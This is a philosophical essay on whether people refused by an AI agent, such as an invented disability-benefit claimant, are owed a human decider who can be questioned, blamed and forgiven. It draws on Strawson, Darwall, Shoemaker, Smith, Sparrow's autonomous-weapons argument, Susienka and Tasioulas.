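# Answerability and moral address when a machine decides about a person

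## What it means to hold someone answerable

To hold someone answerable for a decision is to demand that they give the reasons that justify it. People do this over broken promises and bad service as well as serious wrongs, and since the 1960s many moral philosophers have treated the practice as the best clue to what responsibility is. People who make this demand assume that someone made the decision. When a machine refuses a benefit or a treatment, the decision subject (the person the machine decides about) may be unable to find anyone who did.

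An AI agent is an artificial-intelligence system that pursues a task by taking steps and making decisions without a human approving each one. A responsibility gap arises when a machine causes harm and nobody meets the usual conditions for being responsible for it. An organisation can try to close such a gap by naming a stand-in, a human who answers for the AI agent's decisions although they did not make them. Whether a stand-in gives the decision subject what she has a right to depends on what that right is. Philosophers worked on that question long before anyone asked it about machines.

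In an invented case, Amira applies for a disability benefit, and an AI agent processes her file and refuses the claim. The letter she receives has the name of an official, Hale, on it, but he has not read her file. He is responsible for 400 such decisions in an eight-hour day, which leaves him at most 72 seconds for each.

Amira might make four demands. She might want to question the decider about what became of the letter from her doctor, and ask again if the reply doesn't address her question. She might want a justification, meaning the reasons that made it right to refuse her. If the reasons turn out to be bad, or if there were none, she might blame whoever decided. Later, she might forgive. Forgiveness is an odd sort of demand because it is hers to give, but it requires somebody who wronged her and who can own up to it.

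A justification differs from a causal explanation, which gives Amira only the cause of the refusal. Smith (2012), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, uses the example of a person who is asked "Why are you so short?" He can at most explain his height; it would make no sense to demand that he justify it. Similarly, a printout showing that a missing form had lowered Amira's score would explain the refusal but leave open whether a missing form is a good reason to turn anyone down.

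### Reactive and objective attitudes

Amira might reasonably want more than a correct decision. P. F. Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), a lecture to the British Academy, is the classic account of why people want more from each other. Its official topic was whether blame and punishment would lose their justification if determinism were true, but Strawson first set punishment aside and looked at what people feel when they deal with each other directly: gratitude, resentment, forgiveness, love, hurt feelings. These reactive attitudes are responses to the good will, ill will or indifference that people show in their conduct. If a man accidentally treads on a woman's hand while trying to help her, it may hurt just as much as if he had done it out of contempt, but she will not resent it in the same way. Resentment reflects a demand for some degree of goodwill or regard. People feel indignation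 when someone fails to show that regard to others, and guilt when they fail to show it themselves.

Strawson then asked what makes resentment go away. Some pleas cancel it for a particular injury, such as that the person didn't know, was pushed or was left no alternative. These pleas show only that the injury did not express a lack of regard, and he remains as responsible an agent as before. Other pleas concern the person himself, such as that he is only a child or that his behaviour is purely compulsive. In these cases people tend to move to what Strawson called the objective attitude, in which they see the other as something to manage, treat, train or avoid. They can still feel fear, pity and even some kinds of love towards him, but not resentment, gratitude or forgiveness. Strawson remarked that one may fight such a person but "cannot quarrel with him", and may talk and even negotiate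 with him but "cannot reason with him", or can at most pretend to.

The remark fits Amira's dealings with the AI agent rather well. Suppose the department lets her type objections into a chat window, and the agent responds, requests a document and perhaps reverses the refusal. In Strawson's terms, she has talked and negotiated with it. Whether she has also reasoned with it depends on whether an AI agent is a fit object of more than the objective attitude, and philosophers disagree about that. *Reactive Attitudes in Human-AI Encounters* (De Ruiter, 2026) surveys the positions. Fabio Tollon and Daniel Tigard would exempt AI systems from the reactive attitudes, in Tigard's case because such systems can show neither good nor ill will. Gregory Antill argues that an AI agent could have attitudes in the relevant sense if certain principles brought its values, goals and behaviour into line. De Ruiter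 also interviewed eleven people attached to AI companions on Replika or ChatGPT, and found that they switched between the reactive and objective attitudes and became more objective when something went wrong. These people had chosen a machine for company, so their reactions are a poor guide to how a refused claimant would feel.

De Ruiter also reports an example from Andrew Rebera that shows the problem without settling what machines are. A driverless car hits a pedestrian, who is angry and looks for a driver to blame, but there is none. Resenting the car seems out of place. The designers are better candidates, but they allowed for such an accident rather than running her down. Rebera thinks that failing to find a target for her anger harms the victim further, because it leaves her unable to make moral sense of what happened to her.

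The case also depends on how the department sees Amira. Strawson noticed that people can take the objective attitude toward ordinary adults, either as a refuge from the strains of involvement or as an aid to policy. An office that issues hundreds of decisions a day has both motives. *Moral Patiency Partially Grounds Moral Agency*, by Behdadi, distinguishes two ways of treating someone as a participant in moral life. She can be treated as a possible target of moral claims, or as a source of them, someone to whom one may have to answer. A department could care a good deal about Amira's welfare without ever seeing her as a source of claims. Behdadi argues that people who stop seeing someone that way become worse at noticing morally relevant facts about her. The argument concerns beings whom others usually excuse from moral responsibility, such as young children and animals, but nothing in it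 seems to limit it to them.

Strawson wrote that to ask for forgiveness is partly to acknowledge that the other person might properly resent the attitude one showed, and partly to repudiate that attitude. To forgive is to accept the repudiation and give up the resentment. On this account, asking for forgiveness requires an attitude to disown, and Hale had none toward Amira's claim because he never looked at it. He may have been indifferent to all 400 claimants, and he could repudiate that indifference, but it is distinct from the refusal of her claim.

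### Blame as a message

If resentment makes no sense towards a small child, it must require its target to have some ability that the child lacks. Gary Watson, and after him David Shoemaker, explained this through moral address, which means speaking to someone as a being who can understand a moral claim and respond to it. On this view, blame is a message that presupposes a hearer who can understand it. Macnamara's *Blame, Communication, and Morally Responsible Agency* sets out the argument that Watson, Shoemaker and Stephen Darwall share.

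One argument starts from the idea that a morally responsible agent is someone whom others can sensibly blame. Blame is addressed to the wrongdoer. Macnamara compares it with a mother's demand that her children clean their rooms. If their grandmother overhears and cleans the rooms herself, the mother has not got the response she wanted, because she wanted the children to do it, and to do it because she said so. Nobody is eligible for a role unless they can do what it consists in; a person who cannot make promises, for example, cannot be a groom. The role of an addressee is to give the message uptake. For blame, this means sincerely acknowledging the fault, typically by feeling guilt and expressing it in apology and amends. A being that cannot do this cannot be an addressee of blame, so it is not a morally responsible agent, however clever it is in other ways. Philosophers in this debate usually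 have psychopaths in mind as the example of such a being.

Watson and Shoemaker disagree about what blame communicates. For Watson, blame is a demand, and the hearer must be able to recognise the blamer's authority to make it. For Shoemaker, blame is also an invitation to feel what the injured person feels, so he requires the hearer to be capable of empathy. The difference could matter for machines, since a system might track who has authority over what without feeling anything.

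Many people who have done nothing wrong are still eligible to receive blame. Macnamara compares this eligibility to the minimum qualification for a job. Hale clearly meets it, because he can understand a complaint, feel guilt and apologise. But the grandmother could clean a room, too. If Amira's blame seeks an acknowledgement of wrongdoing from the one who refused her, an apology from somebody else may not satisfy it, even if he is able and willing to give one.

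T. M. Scanlon rejects the premise that blame is a message, because people often blame silently and he does not see how a private state of mind can be a communication. He says that expressing blame to someone who cannot appreciate it may be pointless, but that this does not make the blame itself inappropriate. Macnamara replies that "communication" can mean either the act of sending or the thing sent. A "No Trespassing" sign is a message even while it is still in the garage, and so is resentment that someone keeps to herself. This explains how silent blame can have an addressee, but it is less clear that it answers Scanlon, because a sign on an island where nobody can read is still a sign, and the only thing wrong with putting it there seems to be that it is pointless. Amira would get little comfort whichever of them is right, because even if she may properly blame a thing that cannot take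 in her blame, she will get no acknowledgment from it.

### Darwall's theory

Darwall based a theory of moral obligation on address in his book *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006). His shorter version for lawyers, *Law and the Second-Person Standpoint* (2007), centers on an example in which one person is standing on another's foot. Schaab, in *Kant and the Second Person*, calls the person standing on the foot Arnold and the other person Bella.

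Bella can give him a reason to move in two ways. She can get him to see that she is in pain and hope that he minds. A grimace would be enough; she need not speak to him. Anyone in a position to relieve her pain would have the same reason to do so. Or she can demand that he get off. This reason concerns the relation between the two of them, and he can accept it only if he accepts her authority to make the demand. If he does, he must also accept that she will have grounds for complaint if he stays where he is. Darwall calls this a second-personal reason, one that depends on a person's authority to make a claim on another and hold him to it.

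Authority over someone, a valid demand, responsibility to someone, and a second-personal reason are four notions defined in terms of one another. Darwall concludes that premises involving none of them cannot establish any of them. That Bella's pain is bad, or that the world would be better without it, does not by itself give her the standing to order Arnold about. Likewise, it may be a very good thing for Amira to have the money, but this alone would not show that she may demand it, or demand reasons, from anybody.

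Bella can make her demand as the person whose foot it is, or as a member of the moral community. Any member may demand that people keep off each other's feet, and may hold Arnold responsible for the wrong. But as the person he injured, Bella may also claim compensation, release him from paying it, or forgive him. Amira's position is like Bella's. A journalist or a member of parliament can denounce the refusal, but neither can forgive it on her behalf.

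To hold Arnold responsible, Bella also has to suppose that he can see for himself that her demand is legitimate, at least once she points it out, and that he can act on it for that reason. Darwall calls this capacity second-personal competence. He contrasts the demand with advice, where a friend can tell a patient to take her medicine because it is good for her, and can add "trust me" without supposing that the patient will ever see why. Address can fail where this competence or the authority to make the demand is missing. In *Autonomy and the Second Person Within*, her commentary on Darwall's book, Korsgaard stresses that success depends on whether the conditions for making such a demand hold.

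The argument extends to orders backed by rank, as when a sergeant orders a private to do ten push-ups. Her rank gives her an authority he lacks, but in giving an order rather than merely frightening him, she assumes that he can accept her authority and hold himself to the order. She may warn him that he will go into detention if he disobeys. The same warning from someone without the rank would simply be coercion, although detention would be just as unpleasant. If she blames him for disobeying, she thinks that he is to blame and should be able to see it himself. She therefore credits him with an authority she also claims for herself, that of a free and rational person who can hold himself to account. Darwall infers that anyone who addresses a demand to another person is committed to mutual accountability, in which both can make claims and each owes the other a hearing.

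Darwall concludes that any genuine authority, including the state's, must be open to justification to the people subject to it, on terms consistent with their equal standing as persons. The benefits office sets conditions for Amira, requires documents from her and rules on her claim. If Darwall is right, it cannot do these things with authority while treating her request for reasons as impertinent. His argument does not settle whether the office needs a particular official who had the reasons in mind when it decided, or whether a good enough justification from any source would do.

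Asking a question is a small act of this kind. In *From the Second Person*, an interview with 3:AM Magazine, Darwall used the interview as his example. The interviewer expected him to treat being asked as some reason to answer, and so presupposed a standing to ask. In wanting to question the decider, Amira likewise wants someone who will recognise that she is entitled to ask. A search page doesn't offer this recognition, because it returns results to anyone who types in the words, whether or not they have a right to know.

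Darwall also distinguishes esteem from recognition respect. Esteem is regard for a person's merits, and she can lose it by behaving badly. Recognition respect is the regard that anyone may claim simply as a person, and for Darwall it consists in recognising her authority to make claims on others. He contrasts this with the way a boxer respects an opponent's left jab. A department that hurries Amira's case along because it fears her lawyer respects her in the boxer's way. A department that admires her but gives her nobody to talk to has only esteem for her. The philosopher Susienka builds on recognition respect to argue that respect for persons requires a decider whom the decision subject can address.

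### Duties that nobody may demand

Darwall himself describes the man who causes the most trouble for his theory. This man never steps on other people's feet and gives the rule against it more weight than anything else, but he denies that anyone, even God, has the authority to demand that he follow it. He seems to have a duty, know it and fulfill it without anyone having the authority to demand it. If so, duty does not consist in what others may demand.

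Kantian critics reach the same conclusion from the opposite starting point. Schaab quotes Oliver Sensen, who holds that for Kant "making a claim does not by itself generate an obligation"; the binding force comes from pure practical reason, which tests whether the claim could be a universal law. Jens Timmermann adds that in Kant's theory people first find their duties in their own practical consciousness, and only then can make sense of other people's rights.

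Darwall answers that the person who avoids stepping on feet has recognized a requirement but not yet a moral obligation. Logic also imposes requirements. Someone who accepts certain premises must not believe what contradicts their consequences, but nobody has the standing to call her to account if she does, unless perhaps the two of them have set out to reason something through together. Moral obligation is different because somebody may exact it. Darwall takes this idea from John Stuart Mill, who held that others may exact a duty "as one exacts a debt", and that the reproaches of a person's own conscience are one way of exacting it. The authority to do so lies with the whole moral community, including the agent, so Arnold's obligation does not lapse when Bella is asleep or too timid to complain.

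Schaab also defends Darwall against Sensen's objection. In Darwall's account, Bella's demand binds Arnold only if it is one that people may make of each other simply as persons. The test for this is Kant's own categorical imperative, the principle that one should act only on maxims one could will as universal law. Sensen wrongly assumes that Darwall thinks the demand creates Arnold's duty by itself.

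The defence creates a problem. *Rights and the second-person standpoint*, a critical paper on the theory, finds a kind of paradox in holding both that a demand gives people reasons they would otherwise have lacked and that all moral obligation works in this way. Arnold's case illustrates this. If he ought to have moved before Bella spoke, it is unclear what her demand added. If he ought to move only because she spoke, he was doing nothing wrong until then.

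The theory is open to doubt as a thesis about every moral duty, and part of Darwall's reply is a decision about how to use the word "obligation". It is still true, more narrowly, that the foot-avoider cannot consistently accept that Bella has a right to have him keep off her foot, and that he respects the rule rather than her when he follows it. This narrower claim is the one that matters for someone in Amira's position. A department might run a system that never wrongly refused anyone, purely out of devotion to correct payments, and still treat its claimants as people who have no right to ask.

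### Three senses of "responsible"

According to the letter, Hale "is responsible" for the refusal. "Responsible" can describe at least three relations between a person and an action. An action is attributable to someone when it expresses her judgment or values. She is answerable for it when others may legitimately demand that she justify it. She is accountable for it when she is open to blame or sanction.

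Watson separated attributability from accountability in 1996, and Shoemaker's *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011) argued that answerability is distinct from both. In Smith's retelling of his cases, the mother of a serial killer may be unable to stop caring for her son although she judges him worthless. Her love is attributable to her because it reflects who she is, but a demand that she justify it would be misplaced, because it does not rest on any judgment about reasons. Smith also retells the case of a married couple that Shoemaker uses to separate answerability from accountability. Every year Martha hints at what she would like for their anniversary, and every year George brings carnations, the flowers she likes least, until she is too disappointed to go on hinting. In another version, she finds out that he has been having affairs and swings a golf club at him.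 Martha treats George as answerable for falling short of her hopes in the first version, and holds him accountable for breaking the basic terms of the marriage in the second. Shoemaker's later book, *Responsibility From the Margins*, argues for the same division from people's mixed responses to agents with depression, dementia or psychopathy, who seem responsible in some ways and not in others.

Smith's paper, which has the same main title, rejects the division. If Martha, in the carnations example, finally lost her temper and asked George why he bothers, he would still be the same man doing the same thing, and it would be odd if her outburst changed the sense in which he is responsible. Smith suspects that the mother does have reasons for her feelings, which lie in her shared history with her son, since a woman who had given the boy up at birth would hardly feel the same. Smith concedes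 that such examples cannot settle the matter. She holds that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility, and that blaming someone always involves demanding that she justify herself.

Smith seems right about George. Her argument applies less well to institutions, which attach penalties to posts, and she allows that liability to legal punishment may have separate conditions. This is a reason to distinguish the three words in Amira's case, where they apply differently. The department can discipline Hale for the refusal, and perhaps a court can censure him, because his post makes him the person who takes the consequences. To that extent he is accountable. But the refusal is not attributable to him, because he formed no judgment about Amira that it could express. His agreement to put his name to 400 decisions a day without reading them does express his judgment, so he can fairly be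 asked to give reasons for it.

Answerability is the hard part of this case. Amira has the standing to demand reasons, and the department has made Hale the person she deals with. If he passes on the agent's printout, she gets a causal explanation. If he opens the file now and works out why a refusal would be right, she gets a justification, but it was nobody's reason when the decision was made. Shoemaker and Smith, who agree on little else, both hold that people can answer only for what reflects their own evaluative judgment. By that condition, Hale cannot answer for the refusal.

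Someone can also be answerable without being liable to sanctions. Suppose that Hale had read the file himself and refused Amira because he dislikes people who claim benefits, and that the law shielded officials like him from every penalty. The refusal would be attributable to him and he would owe her an answer for it, though no one could sanction him. She could still question him, resent him to his face and, if he repented, forgive him. In the original case, she may be able to get Hale disciplined and still have nobody who can tell her why he refused her, because he did not refuse her. A responsibility gap can therefore be closed for sanctions but remain open for reasons or forgiveness.

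## The argument that respect requires a decider who can be addressed

Suppose the AI agent was right about Amira. Her condition falls just short of what the scheme requires, and an experienced official who read her whole file would have refused her too. Several philosophers would still say the department wronged her, because it left a serious decision about her life to something that could not respect her. If they are right, neither a more accurate machine nor an official whose job is to take the blame for mistakes would remove the wrong.

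In steps, the argument runs like this:

1. A person has a claim to recognition respect in any grave decision about her.
2. Recognition respect requires that someone make the decision about her in particular, understand what it will mean for her, and stand behind it as someone she can address.
3. Only a moral agent, a being that can understand moral claims and act on them, can do that.
4. An AI agent is not a moral agent.
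5. When an AI agent makes the decision, no human makes it.
6. So nobody gives her the respect she has a claim to.
7. This is true whether or not the decision is correct.
8. So a decision made by a machine wrongs her even when it is correct.

The first step is hard to reject, but its restriction to grave decisions needs explaining. Everyone is entitled to recognition respect at all times, including a driver who disputes a parking fine. If that respect always required the decider to be a person, it would be disrespectful to stop anyone with an automatic ticket barrier. The restriction makes more sense as part of the second step, because the more someone stands to lose from a decision, the more attention she can demand from whoever makes it.

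The argument depends mostly on that second step, which combines a requirement about the decider's mind with one about what the decision subject can do. Either can be met without the other. A judge might lie awake over a sentence but never discuss it with anyone, while a press officer who had given the sentence no thought beforehand might answer every question about it well. Philosophers who use the argument mostly defend the requirement about the decider's mind, and seem to assume that meeting it also gives the decision subject a chance to question the decider.

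Whether machines are moral agents is a separate dispute, and one can test the argument's other steps by assuming that they are not. The claim that no human makes the decision is open to doubt, because some human chose the machine, set its task and switched it on. The conclusion is also ambiguous. It could mean that Amira has lost something she had a claim to, or that nobody should have let the machine decide, whatever the alternatives were.

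### Nagel's rule and autonomous weapons

One version of the argument comes from the ethics of war. In his essay *War and Massacre* (1972), Thomas Nagel tried to explain why soldiers must not fight in certain ways, whatever they would achieve by it. He argued that people must treat each other as persons even while trying to kill each other. Whatever someone does to another person intentionally "must be aimed at him as a subject", and it should show an attitude to him and not merely to the situation he is part of. The other person should be able to recognise this attitude as directed at him. An army can meet this condition when it attacks enemy soldiers, but it does not when it starves their countrymen to weaken the soldiers.

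In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow (2016) used Nagel's rule to argue against autonomous weapons. He meant weapons that can search for and choose targets without human oversight, and that are complex enough that it is somewhat uncertain whom they will attack and why, even when they work perfectly. He conceded that such weapons might reliably tell military targets from civilian ones, perhaps better than people can, when used against submarines, tanks or aircraft in a marked-off area. He therefore needed an objection that would hold even if a weapon attacked only people whom the rules of war allow it to attack.

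Sparrow argues that a soldier acknowledges a man's humanity when she checks that he is a combatant before targeting him. In checking, she grants that he might not have been one, and that he would then have had a right that she leave him alone. When a machine picks the target, nobody acknowledges his humanity, and in a fundamental sense "there is no one who decides" whether he should live or die.

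Nagel's rule does not require that the target have a chance to reply. A soldier may respect the man she shoots in every way Nagel requires, even though he will never question her about it. If the rule is sound, it supports the claim that some person must have decided about Amira, but it does not by itself show that she must be able to question that person.

Whether the rule concerns the attacker at all is also disputable. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, suggest that Sparrow may have missed the rule's point. They read Nagel as concerned with the person attacked, whom an attacker respects by targeting him for something he chose to do, such as joining an army, and not for his ethnicity or for being in the wrong place. A sufficiently good machine could do that. They grant that Nagel, writing in 1972, must have assumed that a human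 was doing the targeting. Nagel's words seem to favour Sparrow's reading, though, since an attack can hardly show an attitude to someone if nothing involved in it has attitudes.

### Whether the machine is only a tool

Sparrow raised the most serious doubt about his own argument, which treats the robot as the one doing the killing. One could equally regard the robot as a tool that an officer uses to kill. The relation Nagel requires would then hold between the officer who authorises the launch and the people who die. The officer does not know who they are, but neither does an officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away. A landmine kills whoever steps on it, so its victim is not yet determined when soldiers lay it. If respect is possible with these weapons, Sparrow could not see why it should be impossible with a robot.

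He noted that the comparison can also count against autonomous weapons, since many people are uneasy about landmines too. He added that the more promoters praise these weapons for making complex decisions alone, the harder it is to believe that the weapons merely carry out somebody's intention. But he accepted that some of the "autonomous" weapons then in development would probably have no agency, and that the tool description may be correct for those.

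In a reply that shares his title, *Robots and Respect* (2016), Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves argued that there is no real distinction between autonomous weapons and accepted ones. If a robot cannot convey an officer's respect to the enemy, it is hard to see how a missile or a mine can, and most people who object to robots are not prepared to give up missiles.

The tool description can also be applied to Amira's case. The director of the benefits department bought the system knowing that it would refuse some claimants, so perhaps the director refused Amira, in the way that a soldier who lays a mine kills the person who steps on it. Amira would then have a decider to address. She could blame the director for using the system, and the director could explain why the department bought it. But the director could not tell her why her doctor's letter was not enough. The soldier has no similar explanation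 to leave out, because a mine kills whoever steps on it. Amira was refused on the basis of an assessment of her in particular, which the director did not make. The tool description therefore gives her someone to blame, but nobody she could ask for their reasons for refusing her.

Jenkins and Purves had said that a difference between robots and missiles was missing, and they later supplied one with Michael Skerker. Skerker and colleagues start from the idea that soldiers on both sides give up their right not to be attacked by each other. A person can give up such a right only to someone who has duties, because whoever gains the permission to attack must be able to judge when to use it. They argue that an AI agent cannot have duties, since it has no life to lose and so cannot appreciate what a life is worth. Nor can an officer pass his own permission on to it. A client who lets her accountant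 see her financial papers has not allowed him to send them to another firm, and an executive in the middle of a negotiation cannot hand over his authority to his seven-year-old daughter. On their account, an officer who sends out a robot to choose targets gives the task to something that was never permitted to do it, while a submarine officer who fires a missile uses his own permission, however far away the target is.

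Someone might object that a machine good enough to follow the rules of war must understand them, and would therefore be a moral agent. Skerker and colleagues answer by distinguishing three ways soldiers go wrong. Some mistake a camera for a gun, some weigh the moral considerations badly, and some judge correctly but react too late or miss. A machine could break the rules less often than soldiers simply by seeing better and reacting faster, without any moral understanding. The reply seems good, and it applies outside war too. An AI agent might make fewer errors than Hale's colleagues because it never loses a page or gets tired.

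This version has an advantage over Sparrow's because it identifies a human wrongdoer. A soldier wounded by a robot can rationally resent the officer who sent it. But the argument depends on the disputed doctrine that soldiers on both sides of a war have equal standing, which the three philosophers do not try to prove. They aim to explain why many people recoil from the idea of death by robot, and one of them admits to finding such a death no worse than death at the hands of a terrorist.

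Their account of soldiers rests on an account of the police. People give up certain rights against arrest and detention to officers who follow the rules, because otherwise nobody could protect anyone. By the same reasoning, a defendant would be liable to imprisonment by a court made up of people with duties, and a judge could not pass the power to sentence on to a machine, just as the accountant could not pass on the papers. The argument best suits decisions that use force on people, so it fits Amira's case less well. The department that refuses her a benefit does not arrest or imprison her, so it doesn't need her to have given up any right of that kind.

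Sparrow's *Robots and Respect Revisited* turned from autonomous weapon systems to autonomous military operations. At this larger scale, it is less plausible to describe the machines as tools. A commander who sends one weapon against tanks in a marked-off valley intends something fairly definite. If machines also decided what to attack and in what order, the commander would have intended much less of what happened.

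The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* reaches the same conclusion more directly, arguing that if it is wrong to treat persons as mere means, it seems wrong to let a mere means decide how to treat them. This doesn't follow. A department treats Amira as a mere means if it exploits her for its own purposes, and a tool can assess her without anyone exploiting her. The article also accepts that respect is preserved as long as humans either make the decision or act on a system's output. The second condition is too easy to meet, since Hale acts on the output when his name goes on the letter.

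### Bearing the moral weight

Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, applies the argument to judges and doctors. They usually have time to think, unlike soldiers, and they already have duties to the person in front of them. She argues that handing their gravest decisions to AI degrades that person even if the system always reaches the same conclusion human experts would have.

Susienka argues that when a judge merely reads out a sentence that a machine has calculated, the judge's own part in the decision is missing. This differs from the usual responsibility gap, because everyone in the courtroom knows who the judge is and there may be no error for anyone to answer for. Someone still has to "bear the moral weight", which means endorsing this judgment for this person, aware of what it will do to that person's life. A person facing life in prison, or refusal of cover for a treatment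 that would save her, should have someone who appreciates those stakes both make the decision and tell her about it.

This is why blame for errors is not enough. If a health insurer dismisses a manager every time its system wrongly refuses a treatment, the patients it wrongly refused have somebody to blame. But a patient who was correctly refused, and who will die, has nobody who must answer to her, because the insurer makes people answer only for mistakes. She needs to hear from someone who took the decision seriously as much as the other patients do.

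Susienka gives several reasons why a machine cannot bear this responsibility, among them that it has no body, no self-consciousness and no share in human vulnerability. Her weakest argument is that AI judges people by their postcode or by how people like them have fared, and that probability tells us nothing about any individual case. That is too strong. A doctor who recommends an operation because it helped most patients with the same tumour is also relying on what happened to other people, and nobody thinks this insults the patient. An AI agent can also read Amira's whole file, including the letter from her doctor, rather than rely on a few such facts. Susienka's case is better without this argument, since somebody must still take responsibility for applying the result to Amira, however closely the agent reads her file.

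In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024) reaches a related conclusion about courts from the nature of legal reasons. Even a system that accurately predicted how a good judge would decide a case would do so through correlations, such as those between patterns of syntax in legal texts. It could reach the right outcome without the rationale that makes that outcome right. If so, Amira could be correctly refused and given a page of sound reasons, even though she was not refused for those reasons.

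It is less clear how much a decider must feel. Susienka writes that a life-changing decision about someone else ought not to leave us unmoved, and that we should worry about a judge who is. But experienced judges sentence people every week, and some of them must be unmoved. If that gives a defendant a complaint, human courts wrong people constantly, and the defendants usually can't tell. Skerker and colleagues avoid this difficulty by requiring only that the decider be capable of acting for moral reasons, whether or not she does so in a given case. That seems too weak for judges and doctors. Hale is capable of caring about Amira, but that capacity doesn't help her. A reasonable standard lies between the two. Whatever her mood, the decider must have considered the case and made the judgment her own.

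This standard already matters in some Chinese courts. The *Commentary On John Tasioulas* cites an April 2025 press report about an AI platform called Phoenix, which analyses the case and drafts a judgment for a judge to review and sign. The courts had reportedly used it in more than 15,000 cases and become nearly 40 per cent more efficient. A judge could sign a draft after fully endorsing it or after hardly reading it, so by Susienka's test we cannot tell from the number of signed judgments how many defendants got what they had a claim to.

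Bearing the weight, as Susienka describes it, also doesn't guarantee the decision subject an answer. She takes recognition respect from a 1977 paper by Darwall, who tied it to people's authority to make claims on each other in a book almost thirty years later. A judge could take a defendant completely seriously, announce the sentence and leave without letting him respond. Darwall's later theory is needed to show that the judge must also hear him out. Susienka's argument is compatible with that theory. A judge who has made a decision her own has reasons to give if the defendant asks, and it would be strange to claim to respect him while refusing to give them. But someone who accepts Susienka's argument and rejects Darwall's theory has no obvious reason to agree that the defendant is entitled to ask.

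### Tasioulas and the right to a human decision

Susienka concludes that people have a right to a human decision in at least some cases, and credits the legal philosopher John Tasioulas as being among those who proposed it. In *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a lecture at Windsor Castle, Tasioulas (2023) approached the right through the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who built a simple chatbot called Eliza in the 1960s. Eliza imitated a psychotherapist by turning patients' statements into questions. Weizenbaum was alarmed by articles in medical journals that proposed using such programs to treat hundreds of patients at once. He decided that the important question was whether some tasks do not properly belong to machines, however well machines might perform them. Tasioulas narrowed this to whether people have a human right to have other humans make certain decisions about them.

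He would base the right on dignity, and dignity on rational autonomy, which is the ability to step back from one's inclinations and from what society approves of, examine them, and choose accordingly. He contrasts using this ability with having one's preferences satisfied, which can happen without any reasoning. A claimant who receives the correct decision from a machine may be in that position, because nobody has given her anything to reason about.

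This supports Amira's demand for a justification. It gives less support to the demand that a human should have decided, because she could examine good reasons wherever they came from. In an interview for Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, Tasioulas gave further grounds for wanting a human to decide. Even if AI systems reached better decisions, one could ask whether they would be answerable for them, and whether their decisions could show the reciprocity and solidarity possible when one human judges another. Reciprocity seems to require a human decider. A judge and the person being sentenced both know that the judge lives under the same law and could one day be a defendant.

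*The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law* (Tasioulas, 2024) opens with a passage from Plato's *Laws* about two kinds of doctor. One treats slaves, gives orders without explanation and hurries off to the next patient. The other treats free people, asks them about their illness, explains it to them and prescribes nothing until they are persuaded. The slaves' doctor may well prescribe the right medicine, but Plato's contrast concerns how a doctor treats someone who can understand. The same criticism applies to many human officials as well as to machines.

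### Juries, lotteries and fixed thresholds

People have long accepted serious decisions that nobody would explain to them. A criminal jury in England gives no reasons for its verdict, and the law keeps its deliberations secret, so the defendant cannot question the jurors or find out what persuaded them. *The Judicial Duty to State Reasons in the Age of Automation* (Hendrickx, 2024) describes a different rule for judges, who must give reasons whenever they rule in a case. If respect always required a decider whom the affected person could question, every such jury would wrong every defendant, including those it rightly convicts.

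Much of a trial does address the defendant, as a defender of the argument can point out. The prosecution puts the charge to him, he hears the evidence, and a judge directs the jury in open court. But if he is convicted, he still can't get the jurors' reasons. Juries do much better by Susienka's standard, because twelve people sit in a room with the defendant for days and each has to decide whether to convict him. In the Schmidt Sciences interview, Tasioulas himself gave trial by one's peers as an example of a procedure that people value even if a legal expert would decide better. Since jurors don't explain their verdicts, what people value in them must be closer to reciprocity than to answerability. Juries are therefore a counterexample to the claim that a decider must give reasons, but not to the claim that a person must decide.

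Lotteries are harder to accommodate, because in a lottery nobody decides about the person. Suppose a hospital has one dose of a drug and two patients who need it equally. Many people would think a coin toss more respectful than a doctor's choice between them, even with so much at stake. The toss is acceptable because it involves no judgment of the loser. Someone at the hospital can fully justify the result to her by explaining that there was one dose, her claim was as good as the other patient's, and she lost the toss. Amira's refusal, by contrast, implies a judgment that she is not disabled enough, and she can sensibly ask who made it.

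Applying a fixed threshold takes no judgment. Tasioulas illustrates older, rule-based AI with the rule that a person under 18 on polling day may not vote. A computer that turns away a seventeen-year-old does not wrong her, and having an official take moral responsibility for turning her away would be no improvement. Parliament made the decision when it fixed the age, and it can defend that decision to her and everyone else affected.

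Many automated decisions only look like this. Suppose the department refuses everyone whom the AI agent scores below 60. The officials who chose 60 can answer for the cut-off but not for Amira's score of 57, because nobody settled in advance how much a doctor's letter should count. Susienka makes a similar point about lending. A bank may set its system to avoid risky borrowers even if that means turning away some safe ones. A rejected borrower could fairly demand that the bank justify that policy, but she would still not know why she counted as risky.

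Lotteries and thresholds show that a serious decision creates a claim to a human decider only if it also involves judging the person. A program can check whether Amira's savings are over the limit without disrespecting her. But two careful officials could disagree about whether her pain prevents her from working, so she has reason to want somebody who has thought about it to decide.

### The more accurate machine

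If human officials wrongly refused ten in every hundred eligible claimants and the AI agent wrongly refused two, keeping the officials would deny eight more people in every hundred their money so that the others could have a human decider. The department would find it hard to justify this to those eight as a form of respect.

*Robots and Respect* contains the military form of this objection. Jenkins and Purves suggest that if an army may send soldiers on a mission, but could expect fewer civilian deaths by sending autonomous weapons, sending the weapons would be consistent with an ordinary understanding of respect. According to Skerker and colleagues, Sparrow replied that saving civilians does not show respect for the people the weapons target, and that some weapons are evil in themselves because they fail to acknowledge their victims' humanity. Skerker and colleagues are unconvinced by his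 comparison with other forbidden weapons, because poison gas and napalm cause pointless suffering, while a robot that fires an ordinary missile does not.

Sparrow had already questioned the standard behind such comparisons. A soldier who negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants cannot defend himself by saying that other soldiers typically kill three. We expect soldiers to kill no civilians, even though they often fail. This is a fair point about an individual's excuses, but it is less persuasive as advice to a department that must choose between two procedures, knowing that both will produce mistakes.

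Accuracy is part of what respect requires, because an eligible claimant has a right to the money, and an office that could easily avoid violating such rights but prefers not to is hardly taking its claimants seriously as people with claims. A defender of the argument might say that accuracy serves people's welfare while recognition respect concerns their standing, so that no amount of accuracy can make up for a lack of respect. But this overlooks the claimant's right to a correct decision. The claimants whom the machine refuses still lose something, since the ninety-eight correct decisions do not give them anyone to ask. Whether the gain in accuracy outweighs that loss depends on how much more accurate the machine is. Susienka accepts something like this. She allows that AI may sometimes be the best option available, for instance where the alternative is long delay, provided that people are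 honest about what they are giving up.

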